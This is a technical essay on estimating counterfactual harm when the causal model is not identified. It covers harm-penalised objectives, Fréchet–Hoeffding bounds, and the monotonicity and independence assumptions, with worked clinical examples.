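# Estimating counterfactual harm when the causal model is not identified

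## What does a harm-averse agent have to compute?

Counterfactual harm is how much worse off an action leaves a person than they would have been under an alternative. An operation harms a patient who dies after it if they would have lived without it, but not if the disease would have killed them anyway. Medicine's maxim "first, do no harm" puts a doctor's duty not to injure above the duty to help. Philosophers have a more general account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned that account into a number that a decision-maker can weigh against other things. They had machine-learning systems in mind, but the mathematics is the same for a doctor or a public agency.

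In this literature, an agent is any person or system that chooses an action affecting someone else. A harm-averse agent will risk harm only for a greater benefit. Counterfactual harm is hard to estimate because it depends on two outcomes for the same person, and nobody ever sees both. Much of the statistical work on harm is about what experiments and records can establish, what has to be assumed, and what an agent should do if the answer remains uncertain.

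### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

Statisticians write the problem in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes one person would have under each available action. Let Y0 be a patient's outcome under the default action and Y1 their outcome under the proposed action, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. Once the agent acts, only one of these outcomes occurs, and the other remains counterfactual. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) calls this by its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

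The agent measures harm against a default action, which somebody has to choose as an input. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging whether a medicine is harmful, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent.

With two possible outcomes under each action, there are four kinds of patient:

| | Recovers under the action (Y1 = 1) | Does not recover under the action (Y1 = 0) |
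|---|---|---|
| **Recovers under the default (Y0 = 1)** | recovers either way | harmed |
| **Does not recover under the default (Y0 = 0)** | helped | never recovers |

Epidemiologists have sorted people this way for decades. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* recounts that Greenland and Robins described four types of response to an exposure in 1986. Some people are "doomed" to get the disease with or without the exposure, some are "immune" either way, some get it only if exposed, and some get it only if not exposed.

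In a trial where 50% of patients recover under the default and 80% under the action, the top row of the table must add up to 50% and the left-hand column to 80%. These totals give the marginal distributions, meaning the distribution of outcomes under each action separately. The four cells give the joint distribution, which describes how the two outcomes are paired within the same patients. The probability of harm, P(Y0=1, Y1=0), is the top right cell, which the row and column totals do not determine.

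Wu and Wang (2026) describe two groups of patients in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. In each group, 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it. The treatment saves 20% and kills nobody in one group, but saves 50% and kills 30% in the other. The average treatment effect (the mean outcome under the action minus the mean outcome under the default) is 0.2 in both groups.

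### From harm to an objective

To get from this table to a decision, the agent needs a measure of how good each outcome is for the person affected. Call that utility U. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a, relative to a default ā, for a person with known characteristics x and observed outcome y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the person might have had under the default. Each of these hypothetical outcomes counts in proportion to its probability, given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the default would have left the person better off, so that a chance that the action helped cannot cancel a chance that it hurt. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

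That is the harm once the outcome is known. Before acting, an agent averages this harm over the outcomes the action might produce to get the expected harm, E[h]. If utility is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the maximum is 1 for harmed patients and 0 for everyone else, so expected harm equals the probability of harm.

When outcomes can take more than two values, the proportion of people harmed can differ from the expected loss. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both, calling the first the harm rate and the second the harm value. Wu and Wang describe a group of ten people in which a treatment raises the outcome of five by 1 and lowers that of the other five by 0.8. The harm rate is one half. Averaged over the group, the expected harm is 0.4 and the expected benefit is 0.5. The average effect is therefore 0.1, so an agent that considered only the average effect would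 treat all ten.

Benefit minus harm in that group is 0.1, the same as the average effect, and this is no accident. Richens and colleagues prove that for any action and any default

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

so the difference in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The proof is short. Suppose a person would get utility u under the action and v under the default. Then max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} is just u − v, whichever of the two is larger. Average this over the population. The average of u − v is the average of u minus the average of v, and each of those averages needs only one marginal distribution.

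The difference between benefit and harm therefore doesn't depend on the joint distribution, although benefit and harm each do. In the running example, benefit minus harm is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 whatever the four cells contain. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) gives the same relation for binary outcomes, where the probability of harm equals the probability of benefit minus the average treatment effect. An agent that knew this effect and either probability could calculate the other probability.

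The decomposition also explains why an agent that maximises expected utility takes no special care over harm. Add the same amount to an action's expected benefit and to its expected harm, and its expected utility does not move. Such an agent would as soon help 30 people in a hundred and harm none as help 40 and harm 10. To build in the asymmetry, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and have the agent maximise

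E[U] − λE[h]

The parameter λ is the agent's harm aversion. As the decomposition shows, expected utility already counts harm once, and λ is the extra weight the agent gives it. The agent therefore demands 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. At λ = 0 it simply maximises expected utility, and a negative λ would make it seek harm out.

Koch and colleagues call a utility standard if it depends only on the action and its outcome, and counterfactual if it also depends on the outcomes the alternative actions would have produced. In this objective, expected utility, E[U], is standard and λE[h] is counterfactual. Statisticians disagree about whether a decision-maker should have counterfactual preferences, but an agent that has them must evaluate both terms.

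It might seem that ordinary caution would do the same job with less trouble. Richens and colleagues have an example against this. Alice has put $80 in the stock market and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation also of $100. Her software assistant can do one of three things:

- multiply the investment by some factor up to 20;
- make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain;
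- cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

The default is to leave the money alone. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however the penalty is set. With a small penalty it prefers to scale the investment up, and with a larger one it cancels, since the variance includes market swings that Alice would have faced without any assistant. A harm-averse assistant compares each result with what the untouched investment would have returned in the same market. By that comparison the $10 trade hurts Alice in no market whatever, and the assistant chooses it once λ passes roughly 12. (Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20.)

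The variance of returns under an action is a property of one marginal distribution. To compute harm, an agent must pair each return with the return Alice would otherwise have had in the same market. The pairing is easy in this example because both returns depend on the same market movement. Patients' outcomes usually have no such visible link.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues obtain the joint distribution of the potential outcomes from a structural causal model. Such a model gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for all other, unobserved influences on the variable. It also specifies the probability of each value of the noise. Once the noise is fixed, everything in the model is determined. To find out what would have happened to a patient under another action, one keeps that patient's noise the same, changes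 the action and runs the functions again. The model therefore determines both potential outcomes for every possible patient, and the noise probabilities then give their joint distribution.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease from which half of patients recover untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so the overall recovery rate is 80%. Treatment 2 has the same recovery rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Richens and colleagues hold that doctors would favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

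The model behind this has three hidden traits, which the authors assume to be independent of one another. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they recover from the disease if left alone. Some 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The rules for recovery are then:

- without treatment, a patient recovers if robust;
- with treatment 1, a patient recovers if robust or not resistant;
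- with treatment 2, a patient recovers if not allergic.

Multiplying out the probabilities gives the share of each response type, relative to no treatment:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% |
| Helped | 30% | 40% |
| Harmed | 0% | 10% |
| Never recovers | 20% | 10% |

Under treatment 1, the only patients who die are resistant and not robust, and they would have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, and their share is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) also says that treatment 1 never causes harm and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. The decomposition holds in both columns, as 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

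The harm-penalised objective is 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, and 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ. If treatment 2 were the only treatment available, the agent would still give it as long as λ stayed below 3, because it helps four patients for each one it harms. Above 3, the agent would withhold treatment and forgo a 30-point gain in recovery. The decision therefore depends on both λ and the expected harm of 0.1 that it multiplies.

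The harm of zero for treatment 1 follows from the recovery rule, under which a robust patient always recovers. The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 follows from the assumption that the allergy is equally common among robust and other patients. If only patients who would have died without treatment had the allergy, the harm of treatment 2 would be zero, but a trial would still show recovery rates of 80% with treatment 2 and 50% without treatment.

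### Before the choice and after the outcome

The 0.1 is an expected harm, the quantity an agent needs in order to choose. A coroner or hospital review board instead asks whether the treatment harmed a particular patient whose outcome is known. The definition of h also covers that case, and can give a very different number.

Wu and Wang set out computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard procedure in three steps. For a patient who has died after treatment 2, the first step is to infer the patient's noise from what happened. The death means that the patient was allergic, and because allergy and robustness are independent in the model, the chance that they were also robust remains one half. The second step is to change the action to no treatment, and the third is to compute the outcome, which is recovery if the patient was robust. The harm attributed to the treatment is therefore 0.5. For a patient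 who recovered after treatment 2, the harm is zero, and averaging over the 20% who die and the 80% who recover gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1 again. A death after treatment 1 has a harm of zero, since that patient was certainly not robust.

The review board has the same difficulty as the agent, even though it sees the outcome. The board's figure of 0.5 is the probability of harm divided by the death rate under treatment 2, and only the death rate comes from data.

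### The missing quantity

After a large and well-run trial, an agent knows the recovery rate under each action, and so the expected utilities. Somebody has chosen the default, and λ is a matter of values. To compute E[h], the agent also needs the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) note in *Counterfactual Harm* that a randomised trial of a new treatment against the standard of care identifies the marginal distribution of each outcome but not their joint distribution.

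Richens and colleagues derive their results by assuming that the agent knows the structural causal model. They concede that this is unlikely in complex domains, and suggest that an agent without the model could use an upper bound on harm instead. For a single action with a yes-or-no outcome, the agent lacks only one number. The two recovery rates fix the row and column totals of the four-cell table, so knowing any one cell would give the other three. The trial doesn't measure any cell directly, because each patient received only one of the two treatments.

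## Why does a perfect experiment not reveal how many people are harmed?

Even if a trial assigned millions of patients at random, none dropped out, and all of them kept to their assigned treatment, the agent still wouldn't know how many of them the action harms. It would know only that 50% of patients recover under the default and 80% under the action, with negligible error.

The two arms of a trial contain different people. Randomisation makes the arms alike as groups, which is enough to compare their average outcomes. The share of people harmed is also an average, but as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out, every term in it compares two outcomes of the same person, and the other arm doesn't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

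A counterfactual can therefore be well defined even if no experiment can measure it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats this as a question of realizability, meaning whether some physical procedure could produce samples of the quantity, including the dependence between different outcomes of the same unit. To sample Y0 and Y1 together, an experimenter would have to treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time. Observing each patient with and without treatment in turn comes closer, but the second outcome is measured later, when the patient may have changed, and the method doesn't work if the first outcome can be death.

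### One free number

Let q be the probability of harm in the running example. Half of patients recover under the default, so if the action harms a share q, the share who recover either way must be 0.5 − q. The other two cells follow in the same way from the totals:

| | Y1 = 1 | Y1 = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y0 = 1** | 0.5 − q | q | 0.5 |
| **Y0 = 0** | 0.3 + q | 0.2 − q | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

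The rows and columns add up correctly for any q, so the only other requirement is that no cell be negative. The two cells on the right meet it only when q is between 0 and 0.2, so the action could harm anywhere from no patients to one in five. Benefit, the bottom left cell, is always 0.3 larger than harm, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

The same steps work for any pair of recovery rates. The four cells are q, P(Y0=1) − q, P(Y1=0) − q and P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) + q. Requiring each of them to be at least zero gives

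max(0, P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1)) ≤ P(Y0=1, Y1=0) ≤ min(P(Y0=1), P(Y1=0)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, credit to Boole in 1854, Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1957. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval follows from the same information, because every q between them gives a table of valid probabilities. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived them by linear programming. They treated the unknown joint probabilities as variables and the experimental results as constraints, then solved for the largest and smallest values of the probability that an exposure is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome. This is the probability of harm when the exposure is the treatment and the outcome is death.

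The difference between the upper and lower bounds shows how much a trial leaves uncertain. It equals the smallest of four numbers: the recovery and failure rates under the default, and the recovery and failure rates under the action. In the running example, that is the 20% failure rate under the action. A treatment after which 99% of patients recover can harm at most 1% of them, so a trial nearly determines the harm rate. The interval is widest when 50% recover in each arm, and harm could then be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A treatment that does nothing would produce that result, and so would one that reversed every patient's outcome.

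The lower bound rises above zero only when the action does worse than the default on average. If 80% of patients recovered under the default and 50% under the action, between 30% and 50% would be harmed. When the action does better on average, as in the running example, no trial of this kind can rule out the possibility that it harms nobody.

Treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it. A trial can determine what share of patients are robust and what share are allergic, but not what share are both. Richens and colleagues get a harm of 0.1 by assuming that the two traits are independent. With the same recovery rates, harm would be 0 if no robust patient were allergic, and 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust.

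### Three models with the same results

Real mechanisms could produce these alternatives. Richens and colleagues prove this in two lemmas by constructing structural causal models that generate them.

The first lemma shows that, for any recovery rates, some structural causal model reproduces them and makes each patient's outcomes under different actions independent. The construction gives every patient a separate noise variable for each action. In the running example, the default's variable equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the action's variable equals 1 with probability 0.8. The outcome is the value of the variable for the action taken. Because the variables are independent, so are Y0 and Y1, and harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

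The second lemma keeps this mechanism and changes only the probabilities of the noise. It adds a number φ to the probability that the two variables agree at 1 and to the probability that they agree at 0, and takes φ away from each of the two cases in which they disagree. Every row and every column of the table gains φ once and loses it once, so neither recovery rate moves. Harm is one of the cases of disagreement, and becomes 0.1 − φ. To keep all the probabilities at zero or above, φ must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. (The proof attaches the labels "more harm" and "less harm" to the wrong signs of φ, but the result survives.)

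Taking φ at its two limits and at zero gives three models:

| | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0 | φ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Helped | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Never recovers | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| **Recovery under the default** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Recovery under the action** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The left-hand column has the same response types as treatment 1, and the middle column the same as treatment 2. Each column is a coupling, one way of joining the two marginal distributions into a joint distribution. The quantity φ is the covariance between a patient's two outcomes. It is positive if patients who would do well under the default also tend to do well under the action, and negative if the action tends to help patients who would otherwise fail and harm those who would otherwise recover.

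The lemma also holds when there are more than two actions. However many others are available, the three models give the same outcome distribution under every action and differ only in the harm caused by the one in question. Testing a third treatment therefore doesn't help the agent determine that harm. The lemma does require some overlap in utility, so that the worst outcome of the action is worse than the best outcome of the default, and the worst outcome of the default is worse than the best outcome of the action. It also requires outcomes to be uncertain under both actions. If everyone recovered under either of them, the interval of possible harm would have zero width.

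Which model is correct affects what a harm-averse agent should do. With λ = 2, the harm-penalised objective for treatment is 0.8 in the left-hand model, 0.6 in the middle one and 0.4 in the right-hand one, against 0.5 for the default. The agent should treat in the first two cases and withhold treatment in the last, even though the trial results are identical in all three.

### Larger trials, further trials and causal graphs

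A larger sample does not help, because we observe only Y1 for each treated patient and only Y0 for each untreated patient. If patients are independent draws from a large population, the probability of any set of trial results therefore depends only on the two recovery rates. Each possible result has the same probability under all three models, whether the trial has 20 patients or 20 million. Enrolling more patients gives more precise estimates of the recovery rates, 50% and 80%, and therefore of the end points, 0 and 0.2, but it does not close the gap between the end points. A Bayesian's opinion about q for given recovery rates would not change either.

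Small, fixed groups are an odd exception. Christy and Kowalski imagine a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers them money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. The doctor cares only about these six people, so the only randomness is in who received the offer, and there were 20 equally likely ways to pick three patients. Suppose that the true rates of quitting with and without the offer, across all six patients, match the rates in the data. Then the offer would stop zero, one or two of the six from quitting. If it would stop nobody, 8 of the 20 assignments would have produced the observed results. If it would stop one, 6 would have, and if it would stop two, 12 would have. The most likely explanation is therefore that the offer would persuade four patients to quit and stop the other two from quitting.

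Christy and Kowalski conclude that "Evidence is weak, but it exists", and the running example shows how weak it is. The example has 20 patients, ten in each arm, with eight recoveries under the action and five under the default. By the same counting, the chance of these results is 16.4% if the action harms none of the 20, 14.0% if it harms two, and 16.4% again if it harms four, the greatest number possible. The results therefore cannot distinguish no harm from the greatest possible harm, and they barely distinguish either from the value in the middle. Larger trials with the same recovery rates do not strengthen the evidence, because the ratio of the probability at either end point to the probability in the middle settles at about 1.15.

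Repeating the trial in the same population only increases the sample size. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) identifies the joint distribution from several trials in different populations by assuming that transition probabilities are the same in each population. A transition probability is the chance of recovering under the action, given what would have happened under the default. Suppose that at a second hospital 70% of patients recover under the default. In the left-hand model of the table, patients who would recover anyway always recover under the action, and 60% of the others do, so the recovery rate under the action would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%. The middle model gives 80% and the right-hand model 72%, so a trial at the second hospital would distinguish between the three models.

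This gain depends entirely on the assumption. If allergies were more common at the second hospital for some unrelated reason, the agent would infer the wrong amount of harm. Without the assumption, the second trial only gives another interval. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* also offers a test of the assumption. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, use a similar method within one study and apply it to a field experiment on whether mailings increase voter turnout. Instead of hospitals, they use groups of people who differ in their prospects without treatment. Among people with the same untreated outcome, the characteristic that defines the groups must be unrelated to the treatment's effect. Like the assumption about the hospitals, this condition concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody observes together.

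Knowing the causal graph, the diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, doesn't help either. In a randomised trial, the graph has an arrow from action to outcome and no common cause of the two. All three models share this graph. The arrow means that the outcome depends on the action, but it doesn't specify which function connects them for which patient. Tian and Pearl note that probabilities of causation in general depend on the functional relationship between cause and effect, even when nothing confounds the two.

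Richens and colleagues mention that this difficulty disappears in a computer simulation. The noise is known, so a programmer can run the same simulated patient twice, once under each action, and observe both outcomes. The programmer can then calculate the probability of harm, at least for simulated patients, by counting how many are harmed.

### After a death

Suppose a patient has received the action and died, and the review board has to judge whether the action caused the death. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains why such questions are harder than questions about the effect of a treatment. Predicting the results of an intervention requires only the system as it runs under that intervention, while a question about patients who have already died combines the system as it actually ran with the system as it would have run otherwise.

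The board wants P(Y0=1 | Y1=0), the share of those who die under the action who would have recovered under the default. Dividing the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds by the death rate under the action gives

max(0, P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1)) / P(Y1=0) ≤ P(Y0=1 | Y1=0) ≤ min(1, P(Y0=1) / P(Y1=0)).

In the running example, the ratio on the right is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the upper bound is 1. The lower bound is 0, so the trial rules out nothing. Perhaps every patient who died would have lived under the default, and perhaps none would. Before the choice, the same trial at least ruled out harm to more than a fifth of patients, because only a fifth die. Knowing how many die doesn't help us estimate what share of those who died would have lived under the default.

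Richens and colleagues invert the ratio in this bound in their appendix, printing it as P(Y1=0) divided by P(Y0=1). In the running example, the inverted ratio would cap the probability at 0.4, but their own model of treatment 2 gives 0.5 for a patient who has died.

The upper bound drops below 1 only if fewer patients would recover under the default than die under the action. If 10% recovered under the default and 40% died under the action, the action could be to blame for at most a quarter of the deaths. Tian and Pearl write the lower bound in terms of relative risk, which is the death rate with the exposure divided by the death rate without it. When the relative risk is above 1, the probability that the victim would have lived without the exposure is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk). A relative risk above 2 therefore makes it more likely than not that the exposure was to blame, and courts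 have often used 2 as a threshold for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl call this practice conservative because the true probability can be well above the lower bound. A claimant whose exposure raised the death rate by only half could still have a good case, but could not prove it from these rates alone. In the running example, the relative risk is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the formula gives a negative number and the lower bound is just 0.

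Even these limits apply only to patients who received the treatment by chance, as in a trial, or for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to recover. Doctors chose the treatment for most of the patients whose deaths a review board examines. Tian and Pearl show that, for such patients, the two recovery rates from a trial place no limit on the probability that the treatment caused the death.

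## When do monotonicity or independence give a single answer?

The trial in the running example leaves the probability of harm anywhere between 0 and 20%. To get a single number, an agent has to assume how Y0 and Y1 are related in the same person. Researchers mostly use one of two assumptions. Monotonicity means that the action makes nobody worse off or, in the opposite direction, that it makes nobody better off. Counterfactual independence means that a person's outcome under one action carries no information about their outcome under the other. In the running example, the probability of harm is 0 under monotonicity and 10% under independence.

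### Setting harm to zero

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, define monotonicity as zero probability of harm. The harm cell of the four-cell table is then zero, so the recovery rates determine the other three cells, and the probability of benefit equals the average treatment effect, 0.3.

In the opposite direction, the benefit cell is zero and harm equals the average treatment effect with its sign reversed. If 80% recovered under the default and 50% under the action, the action would harm 30%. The trial shows which direction is possible, because an action that hurts nobody cannot lower the recovery rate and one that helps nobody cannot raise it. Both cases fit in one formula:

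P(Y0=1, Y1=0) = max(0, −average treatment effect).

This is the lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound. An agent that assumes monotonicity therefore always settles on the smallest amount of harm that the trial allows.

Assuming monotonicity begs the question for an agent trying to measure harm, since the zero in the running example just restates the assumption. Harm aversion also has no effect on the agent's choices if every available action is monotonic relative to the default, in one direction or the other. The harm-penalised objective is then the default's expected utility plus τ − λ max(0, −τ), where τ is the action's average treatment effect on utility. For any λ ≥ 0, this rises with τ, so the agent ranks actions exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Treatments 1 and 2 from the first section both have a τ of 0.3, so an agent that assumed monotonicity for both would be indifferent between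 them, even though Richens and colleagues invented the pair to show why an agent should care about harm.

The assumption is more useful to the review board when an action does worse than the default. For a patient who has died, the previous section gave a lower bound of 1 − 1/(relative risk) on the probability that the action caused the death. If the action helps nobody, that bound is the exact probability. With recovery rates of 80% under the default and 50% under the action, the relative risk of death is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so 60% of those who die under the action would have recovered under the default. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/(relative risk) as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure. It can be interpreted that way only if the exposure never prevents a case and nothing confounds exposure and disease, and Tian and Pearl complain that the literature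 rarely states either condition.

### When subject knowledge supports monotonicity

Mueller and Pearl give advertising for a new product as an example where monotonicity is self-evident. People who have not heard of a product cannot buy it, so the advertisement cannot lose a sale. But because nobody in the control group buys the product, the trial's upper bound on harm is already zero without the assumption. The same is true of a drug for a disease that nobody survives untreated. Monotonicity adds information only when some people would do well under the default, and then it has to be justified by how the action works. It is plausible for an action that, like treatment 1, adds a way to recover without blocking any other, but much less plausible for a drug with serious side effects.

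A monotonicity assumption can also rule out harm from one part of a mechanism but not from another. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible labels for an image, or of possible diagnoses, and requires the expert to choose from it. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. Such an expert is certain to be wrong if the shortlist omits the correct label, and might also be wrong if the shortlist includes it but having fewer options somehow leads the expert to choose a wrong one.

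Straitouri and colleagues assume that an expert who picks the correct label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Harm is then the share of cases in which the expert would be right without the software and the software's shortlist omits the correct label. Researchers can count these cases before deploying the software, using predictions that experts made without it. The assumption doesn't guarantee zero harm, because it applies only when the shortlist contains the correct label.

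The paper calls its assumption "natural, albeit unverifiable" and urges caution about relying on it where the stakes are high. It also gives a weaker version, in which a shorter list that keeps the correct label never lowers experts' average success rate on a given kind of case. An experiment can check this weaker assumption, but the assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose experts alone are right in 80% of cases, and the shortlist omits the correct label in 5%. In 2% the expert would have been right alone, and in the other 3% wrong anyway. The stronger assumption gives a harm of exactly 2%, while the weaker one allows anything from 2% to 19%. When the shortlist contains the correct label, average success does not fall, so harm in those cases cannot exceed benefit. Only experts who would have been wrong alone can benefit, and they account for 17% of all cases (20% minus 3%), so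 harm can be at most 17% above the original 2%.

### A test that monotonicity can fail

Monotonicity has a consequence that data can contradict. Suppose that, outside the trial, people from the same population choose between the default and the action for themselves. Each person ends up with either their Y0 or their Y1. If Y1 is at least as good as Y0 for everybody, then each person's actual outcome lies somewhere between the two, and so does the average. The recovery rate among all these people, including those who declined the action, must therefore lie between the rates in the two trial arms:

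P(Y0=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1).

In the running example, if the action harms no one, the recovery rate among people who chose for themselves must lie between 50% and 80%. If 85% of them recovered, that would be more than if everyone had taken the action, so at least 5% must have recovered under the default when the action would have failed them. If only 45% recovered, at least 5% must have taken the action and missed a recovery they would have had under the default.

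Tian and Pearl proposed this test in 2000 and proved that no such test can be stronger, because some monotonic model fits any data that pass. Passing does not prove monotonicity. If 65% of the people who chose for themselves recovered, that figure could come from a model in which the action harms nobody or from one in which it harms many.

Mueller and Pearl turn the pass-or-fail test into a measure of how badly monotonicity fails. If the overall recovery rate among people who choose their own treatment falls outside the range between the two trial arms, the size of the gap is a lower bound on the probability of harm. In their invented example, a man sues a manufacturer, claiming that its antidepressant prolonged his depression, and the manufacturer replies that the drug has no mechanism by which it could. In the company's trial, 58% recover with the drug and 47% without it. Among people who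 choose for themselves, 60% take the drug, and 30% of those recover, compared with 50% of those who decline it. Their overall recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 38%, which is 9 percentage points below the lower rate in the trial. The drug therefore harms at least 9% of people, contrary to the manufacturer's claim.

Mueller and Pearl's figures refute the company's claim that its drug cannot harm anyone in this way, but they leave open whether it probably harmed the man. The drug failed 42% of the population (70% of the 60% who took it). It harmed at least 9% of the population, which is about 21% of those failures, but the same data allow that share to be as high as 64%. The figures therefore don't fully support Mueller and Pearl's conclusion that the man has a strong claim.

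Data can also prove monotonicity, though only in rare circumstances. Mueller and Pearl list four conditions, each of which makes the upper bound on harm zero. Two need only trial data, showing either that nobody recovers under the default or that everybody recovers under the action. The other two also need data on what people choose outside the trial. In another invented trial, 67% recover with a drug and 27% without it. Outside the trial, 55% of people take the drug and 40% of them recover, while 60% of those who decline it recover. The people who recovered after declining make up 0.45 × 0.6 = 27% of the population, which equals the trial's recovery rate without the drug. So nobody who took the drug would have recovered without it, which means it harmed none of them. By similar arithmetic, everyone who declined would have recovered with the drug, so it would have harmed none of them either.

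These conditions are exact equalities, so no finite sample can establish that they hold. But when they nearly hold, the possible harm rates still fall in a narrow range. If the recovery rate with the drug were 66% instead of 67%, for example, harm could be at most 1%. Mueller and Pearl therefore suggest replacing monotonicity with a small cap, ε, on the harm rate. The probability of benefit then lies between the average treatment effect and that effect plus ε.

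In one example of a cap on harm, 55% of patients recover in a trial when given a drug, against 46% without it. Among people who choose for themselves whether to take it, almost 79% recover. Together, these data place the proportion of patients harmed between 23.75% and 43.75%. The manufacturer then learns that the drug's molecular mechanism can harm at most 24% of patients, which narrows the range to between 23.75% and 24%. The cap has to come from outside knowledge of this kind, because one calculated from the same data would only reproduce the existing bounds.

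All of these inferences assume that the trial and the outside records describe the same population. Tian and Pearl point out that someone with an unassailable reason to believe in monotonicity could instead treat a failed test as evidence that the populations differ. In the last example, takers and decliners both did far better outside the trial than either arm did inside it. That could be because people are very good at judging whether the drug suits them, or simply because the trial recruited sicker patients.

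### Independence and the identical pills

Richens and colleagues define counterfactual independence for people who share the same known characteristics x. For two different actions, the joint probability of any pair of outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. For binary outcomes this gives

P(Y0=1, Y1=0) = P(Y0=1) × P(Y1=0),

as in the middle model of the previous section, where harm was 0.1. Richens and colleagues use such models mainly as a device in their proofs. They also describe independence as the standard assumption in clinical trials, by which the chance that a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it is simply the rate in the untreated group. (They write the death rate there, but the argument needs the survival rate.) A trial needs no such assumption to compare two recovery rates, so its long use in medicine is no evidence for it.

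Under independence, harm can at least be positive even when the action does better on average. But the estimated harm still depends only on the two recovery rates, so it is 0.1 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2.

The independence formula can be far wrong. Suppose a company sells the same pill under two names, and half of patients recover with it. The default is to give the pill under one name, and the action is to give it under the other. If each patient's biology determines whether the pill works, switching names harms nobody. But the formula implies that switching harms 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients and helps another 25%. A harm-averse agent using this formula would refuse to switch for any positive λ. With λ = 1, it would value the pill at 0.25 under the new name and 0.5 under the original.

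Richens and colleagues make an exception in their definition when the action and the default are the same. They require the two outcomes to be identical, so harm is zero. The 25% in the example therefore comes entirely from counting two labels as two actions.

Monotonicity happens to give the right answer for these pills. But if a switch reversed every patient's outcome, and so harmed 50% of them, monotonicity would still give 0% and independence would give 25%.

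### Independence within groups of patients

An agent who knows something about its patients has to decide where to apply independence. Suppose the running example's population consists of equal numbers of mild and severe cases, with these recovery rates:

| | Default | Action | Harm if outcomes are independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild cases** | 80% | 95% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% |
| **Severe cases** | 20% | 65% | 0.2 × 0.35 = 7% |
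| **Everyone** | 50% | 80% | 5.5% |

Assuming independence across the whole population gives 10%, while assuming it within each group gives 5.5%. If outcomes are independent within each group, they cannot be independent overall, because mild cases tend to do well under either action and severe cases badly. Someone who recovers under the default is more likely to be a mild case, and so more likely to recover under the action too.

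In general, the harm calculated within groups equals the overall figure minus the covariance, across groups, of the two recovery rates. In the table, this is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If the recovery rates with the action were instead 65% for mild cases and 95% for severe ones, the covariance would be −0.045 and the harm calculated within groups would be 14.5%.

An agent that relies on independence thus gets a new estimate of harm whenever it learns of another characteristic that predicts recovery under both actions, even if the treatment and the patients are the same. The estimates would settle once the agent knew everything that determines whether a patient recovers. Each group's recovery rate would then be either 0 or 100% under each action, and the formula would return the true harm. With the identical pills, the agent would divide patients into those the pill cures and those it does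 not, and the spurious 25% estimate of harm would fall to zero. Independence is therefore most defensible when the agent has accounted for every relevant characteristic.

### Beckers's argument from irreducible chance

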